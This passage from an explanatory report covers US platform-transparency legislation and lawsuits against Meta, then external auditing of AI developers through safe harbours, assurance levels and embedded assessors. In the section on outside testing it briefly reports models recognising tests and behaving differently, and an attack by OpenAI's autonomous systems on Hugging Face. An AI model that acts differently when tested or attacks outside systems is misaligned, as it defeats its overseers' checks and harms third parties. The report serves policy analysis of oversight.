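Twice a year, platforms would have to describe the signals their ranking software uses, what it is designed to maximise, and the metrics they use to judge product changes or set pay. Haugen could only guess that staff bonuses at Facebook depended on the MSI figure. Under this rule, outsiders could have checked, unless the FTC accepted that the information was a trade secret.

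Platforms would also report prevalence by geography and demographic group. These breakdowns are cruder than the segmented analysis Haugen wants, because a community that forms around certain pages may have members in every state and age group. The 2023 text doesn't require companies to publish their internal research, experiment results or a list of classifiers by language, all of which she asked for.

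### A safe harbour for researchers who collect their own data

PATA would also protect people who never apply to the NSF. Its legal safe harbour covers scraping, test accounts and data that users donate through a browser extension. Journalists also qualify if they are informing the public about a matter of public concern, protect users' privacy, take care not to mislead users and avoid burdening the platform's systems. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, has campaigned for such protection since 2018.

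The 2023 safe harbour is meant to protect methods like the NYU team's browser extension, but it might not have saved the project. It blocks lawsuits and prosecutions but does not forbid a platform from disabling researchers' accounts, as Facebook did to the NYU team.

Coons has also tried to attach a safe harbour to a separate bill on child sexual exploitation. The amendment, the U.S. Senate's *Establishing a Safe Harbor for Research on Platforms* (2025), expressly allows accounts that imitate minors to see what a platform recommends to them. It excludes genetic data and intimate images the collector knows are non-consensual. PRIA lists the same exclusions for S. 3292, so the current bill probably borrows at least some of this wording.

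### Haugen's connection to the bill

In its notes to a talk Haugen gave in 2022, the Center for Humane Technology, a US group that campaigns for changes in how technology companies design their products, calls PATA a direct response to her and other whistleblowers. That description is the group's own. The talk marked the launch of the Council for Responsible Social Media, which she had joined. Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026) lists the Council among the bill's endorsers, but the Council's endorsements don't bind every member, so this doesn't prove that Haugen supports each clause.

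Haugen had also asked the Senate for a dedicated regulator, but PATA has moved away from that idea. The 2021 draft would have created a new office inside the FTC, according to a guide from Senator Chris Coons, while the 2023 text gives the work to the existing FTC and NSF.

The Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, a 2022 House bill, came closer to her proposal. It would have created a specialist bureau within the FTC. The bill's text also provides for independent research and a research fellowship programme. A bureau with its own technical staff could ask platforms questions that academics had not thought to include in their applications. The bureau would still have been part of the FTC, though, and Congress never passed the bill.

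### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are fairly lenient when a law makes a business state uncontroversial facts about its services, and much stricter when it makes the business express an opinion. Opponents of disclosure laws argue that a platform's moderation choices are editorial opinions, and that forcing the platform to explain them pressures it to change them.

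In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that part of a California law probably violated the First Amendment. The law required platforms to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they handled posts in those categories. The court thought this forced companies to take positions on contested subjects. It suggested that a narrower law might require companies to disclose only whether they moderate a category. In 2022, two other appeals courts had left Texas's disclosure rules and most of Florida's in place, but the Supreme Court set both judgments aside in 2024 and sent the cases back for a fuller analysis.

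PATA's moderation reports are the part most at risk of being struck down. Its drafters can reply that the bill requires figures on each platform's own rules, while California chose the controversial categories itself. Access to existing viewing records looks easier to defend, since the number of people who saw a post is a fact. The safe harbour doesn't require a platform to say anything. The 2023 text also keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part, so research access could survive the loss of the moderation reports.

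The bill creates its own free-speech problem by having the FTC review research before publication. The review is limited to checking for personal information and trade secrets, but a government agency would still read academic criticism of a company before the public could.

### Government access to user data

Data that a platform gives to a university could end up with the police, so the 2023 text forbids any government body to seek PATA data from an approved researcher. Agencies could still seek data directly from the platform, as they can now, and read the public archive.

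That ban doesn't cover data that researchers scrape themselves. Coons's 2025 amendment would close much of the gap by protecting researchers from subpoenas and court orders in investigations of individuals. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes federal agencies obtaining Americans' data through purchases, administrative subpoenas and transfers between agencies, often for immigration enforcement. A legal ban helps only if courts enforce it, which is a good reason to make researchers work inside secure environments and keep as little data as possible.

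### Would companies study less?

Haugen worried that exposure would make Facebook stop studying harm, and Jason Sattizahn's evidence suggests her worry was justified. Sattizahn, who had researched product safety in Meta's virtual reality division, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that after her disclosures the company's lawyers began reviewing, editing and sometimes blocking sensitive research. Meta called the allegations a misleading selection of examples and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that division since the start of 2022. Both accounts could be true, since a company can approve many studies while its lawyers decide what researchers may ask.

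Exposure is not to blame for all of this. School districts suing Meta said in a court filing that the company abandoned a study in 2020 after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and loneliness. That was the year before Haugen's disclosures. Meta said the study's method was flawed. If the districts are right, Meta dropped the study even though its findings were secret.

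PATA offers a partial remedy because outsiders could do some of the research themselves. Meta can't easily stop recording what people view because it needs those records to rank posts and sell advertising. Approved researchers could label the posts and count who saw them, but they couldn't recover findings from interviews or experiments that nobody conducted.

### What lawsuits have produced without the law

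Lawsuits by states and school districts have made public internal Meta documents that Congress has not forced the company to release, including those on the abandoned study. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about child safety, and ordered it to pay $375 million.

That August, days into a trial in California, Meta settled a much larger case with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion while denying the allegations, according to Lau and colleagues. A separate Texas agreement brings the total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Some of the money depends on whether YouTube and TikTok accept similar terms, Scientific American reported. Meta also agreed to limit teenagers' daily use and nighttime access, among other changes.

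An independent auditor would check that Meta complies with the settlement. It would have access to company data, systems and staff, report to a committee of attorneys general, and publish summaries, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Reporting to the states partly addresses Haugen's worry about auditors who want a company to rehire them. However, the auditor can't see legally privileged material, and a company may try to claim privilege over research that lawyers direct. The auditor also wouldn't answer questions from outside researchers, because its job is to check compliance with the settlement.

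Researchers may get some data without PATA, through a new independent research foundation that Meta says it will supply. CyberInsider reports that the data will come from users who consent. This could be useful, but the people who consent may differ from those who don't. In the earlier illustration, 4% of people get 80% of hate-speech views and overall prevalence is 5 in 10,000. If those people were half as likely as everyone else to consent, they would make up about 2% of the sample, and measured prevalence would fall to about 3 in 10,000. PATA would let researchers request a random sample instead.

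Lau and colleagues note that the settlement doesn't stop Congress from legislating. Tobacco is an encouraging but slow precedent. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco products in 2009, 11 years after the main state settlement.

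## From auditing platforms to auditing AI systems

Only an AI developer can see how it trains its models, what its staff do with them before release and what users tell them. Several groups have proposed giving outsiders access to AI companies, for much the same reasons Haugen gave for opening Facebook. By late 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had given a few outsiders access. In her own remarks on AI, Haugen has mostly discussed other remedies.

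### What Haugen has said about AI

In 2021 Haugen used "AI" to mean the software that ranks and filters posts. She told the Senate that engagement-based ranking on Instagram could quickly lead a child from healthy recipes to posts promoting anorexia. She also said that Facebook relied too heavily on AI to catch dangerous content, when by its own estimate the software would probably never find more than 10–20% of it.

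Her 2023 memoir, *The Power of One*, is mainly about Facebook. There is little record from those years of her views on newer AI systems. According to Seniors Discount Club's *Unsettling revelations from whistleblower Frances Haugen*, an undated Australian article, she was concerned about how fast AI was developing without stronger regulation.

She was more specific in June 2026, when she told Pascual that the next major legal battle would be over the AI friends that minors talk to. In October she gave a radio interview, Here & Now's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026); the title refers to the hope of reining in AI. That week, in *We have a $1tn company acting desperate* (Cadwalladr, 2026), an interview about a new film based on her story, she said of employees who keep secrets, "You are a human being first, you're a citizen second".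 The article's warning about AI companies is the interviewer's, not Haugen's.

Haugen does not appear to have called for audits of AI developers or access to their data, and certainly not in the detail she gave Parliament about Facebook. She emphasizes whistleblowers instead. A whistleblower can reveal what staff already know, including things no auditor would think to ask about, but can't supply the result of a test nobody ran. Her current position is closer to Koch (2026) than to the auditing proposals. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argues that OpenAI's latest firings show the danger of leaving AI companies to supervise themselves.

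### A safe harbour in 2024, assurance levels in 2026

Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and his co-authors proposed a safe harbour for AI evaluation in March 2024. AI companies' terms of service banned some necessary safety research, such as trying to make a model produce dangerous instructions, and a company could close the account of anyone who tried. Under the proposal, companies would promise not to sue researchers who tested models in good faith and reported flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. PATA's safe harbour does not protect researchers from account suspension.

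More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. That October the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a related exemption from the law against bypassing technical protections. In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed standard reports for flaws that researchers find, and a shared way to send them to every developer whose model might have the same flaw.

A safe harbour protects people who test AI systems from outside, but Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wants auditors to have inside access. In January 2026 his new institute, AVERI, published a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, with four "assurance levels" that indicate how much an audit can establish. At level 1, auditors test a system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At level 2, they see more non-public information and examine the company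 as well as the model. At level 4, checking is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. This level is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty.

The levels matter because "audit" can otherwise mean almost anything. They are voluntary, but they are useful for judging what the companies agreed to later that year.

### What an outsider can test

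In an algorithm audit, someone other than the system's builders runs a structured test of what an algorithm does and whom it affects. On Facebook, whom it affects is harder to test, because only the company has records of who saw which posts.

A chatbot is easier to test than a social media platform in one respect, since anyone can type a question into it. But rare failures are hard to find this way. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a researcher who runs 3,000 test conversations that resemble real ones will probably not see any.

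- Chance that the researcher sees no failure: 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74%
- Failures per day if users have 100 million conversations: 100,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10,000

The company could find these failures in its own logs, while the researcher would probably conclude that the chatbot was fine. The test conversations might also differ from real ones. A fresh test account can't easily reproduce the situation of a teenager who has confided in an AI companion for six months.

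Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is too late. A model can do serious damage while staff use it internally, long before release. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. And models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The attack arose much earlier in development than the stage outsiders usually test. Apollo was seeking a role as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the example supports it.

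### Who pays and who picks the questions

Third-party assessors, outside organisations that examine an AI developer's models or safety practices, began working inside the two companies in autumn 2026. Haugen objected to research that Facebook directed and to auditors it paid. By the same reasoning, it could be asked who pays the assessors, who chooses their questions and who can block what they publish, although Haugen has not applied these tests to AI companies herself.

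Money looks like the smaller problem at first. METR, a Californian nonprofit with six people working in Anthropic's offices, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI pays Transluce, also a nonprofit, only for computing costs, equipment and desks.

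Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to assess it. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic conceded pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has a separate business helping companies adopt Claude, so it has reasons beyond the fee to want Anthropic to do well.

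An auditor that declines a fee may still have other financial ties to AI companies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and donations from OpenAI employees made up 6%. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. The donations came without conditions, and readers know about them only because Transluce published the figures.

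Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes a wider network of shared donors and former AI company staff among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors. In his reading, laid out in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the forum's standard for independence overlooks recent employment and pending job offers, and it can't deal with an assessor's hope of being given access again. Haugen's worry about paid auditors applies here too, with access in place of the fee. An assessor whose reputation depends on seeing the newest models has a lot to lose if a company doesn't renew the invitation.

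The companies choose their assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires expertise and independence, and rules out anyone who owns shares in the company being assessed. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant further requests for access, although Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Some have much more freedom than others. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). It can set its own priorities, but OpenAI limits the first phase to that run. Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,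 Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems right.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors "employee-like access". Transluce says its six-week pilot is not comparable to that. The pilot is probably near the bottom of AVERI's scale. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

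### What the companies can keep out of print

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that assessors should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) said both companies sought significant control over publication in the negotiations that followed.

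Neither company has a general veto. Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive information. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, because internal use is one of the main reasons for placing assessors inside companies. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is a real but internal check on management.

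Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes another restriction, which Apollo accepted for six people working at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Under such a rule, an assessor who heard from a Facebook engineer in 2020 that Zuckerberg had declined to drop downstream MSI would have needed Facebook's confirmation or a document to publish it. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

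METR's work at Anthropic shows what these terms mean in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

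That reason may be sincere. If AI is speeding up AI research, a detailed account of how it does so could help every competitor do the same, which is part of what worries METR. But a company trying to protect its lead would give the same reason, and readers can't tell from the published version which motive applies. Publishing the list of gaps is much better than hiding them, but readers still have to take someone's word, now METR's instead of Anthropic's.

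The same episode provides the best argument for giving METR access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a secondary account, compares the public and private versions of a report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Like Facebook's 97%, the public statement could be accurate and still leave readers with the wrong impression. METR could see the difference only because Anthropic had shown it the private version.

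### Security and privacy

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Giving more people access also increases the risk of leaks. Reuters reported that the companies have discussed having staff observe assessors at work and barring assessors from working at two labs at once.

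Attackers also target the organizations that assess AI systems. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March. In May, they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

These are good reasons to control how assessors work, but weaker ones for letting the company decide what the public learns. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with unreleased models known only by codenames to the researchers directly involved. Assessors can also work on the company's premises and equipment, as they do at OpenAI. In the harder cases, where the secret is itself the evidence of risk, a regulator could read the unredacted report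 and judge whether each redaction was necessary.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle to studying chatbots than to studying Facebook. Haugen's firehose was limited to posts that reached a large enough audience, but only one person sees a private conversation with a chatbot. To study AI companions, researchers could ask the company to run an agreed classifier over a random sample of teenagers' conversations and release only counts. They would still need to read some conversations to check how often the classifier is wrong, ideally in a secure environment and with names removed. People reveal so much in these conversations that removing names may not hide who they are. Using conversations that users donate avoids the problem of consent, but the sample could be skewed in the same way as Meta's data from consenting users.

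### What the law requires

Voluntary disclosure has been getting worse. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they publish. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, although the two are not cleanly comparable because the 2025 edition used new criteria and added companies. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI zero for its disclosure of how it acquired training data. OpenAI had named only broad sources, such as public information on the internet and material from partners and users.

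Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

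The Act gives academics no right to apply for data, unlike Article 40 of the DSA. A voluntary code of practice under the Act partly provides for audits. Companies that sign it agree to use independent outside assessors for the riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified assessor.

The DSA might also apply to chatbots. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the 45 million threshold for a very large search engine. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it as one. Designation would require OpenAI to assess risks, undergo annual audits and give vetted researchers access to data, but lawyers could argue over whether those duties cover every conversation or only the ones in which ChatGPT searches the web.

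California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. When they release a new model, they must also disclose to what extent they used third-party assessors, though they can comply by disclosing that they used none.

SB 53 goes further on whistleblower protection, the remedy Haugen now prefers. It protects employees who warn of catastrophic risk and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. However, the new protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and only when they report to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. Haugen also took her documents to a newspaper, and SB 53 would not protect an AI company's employee for doing that.
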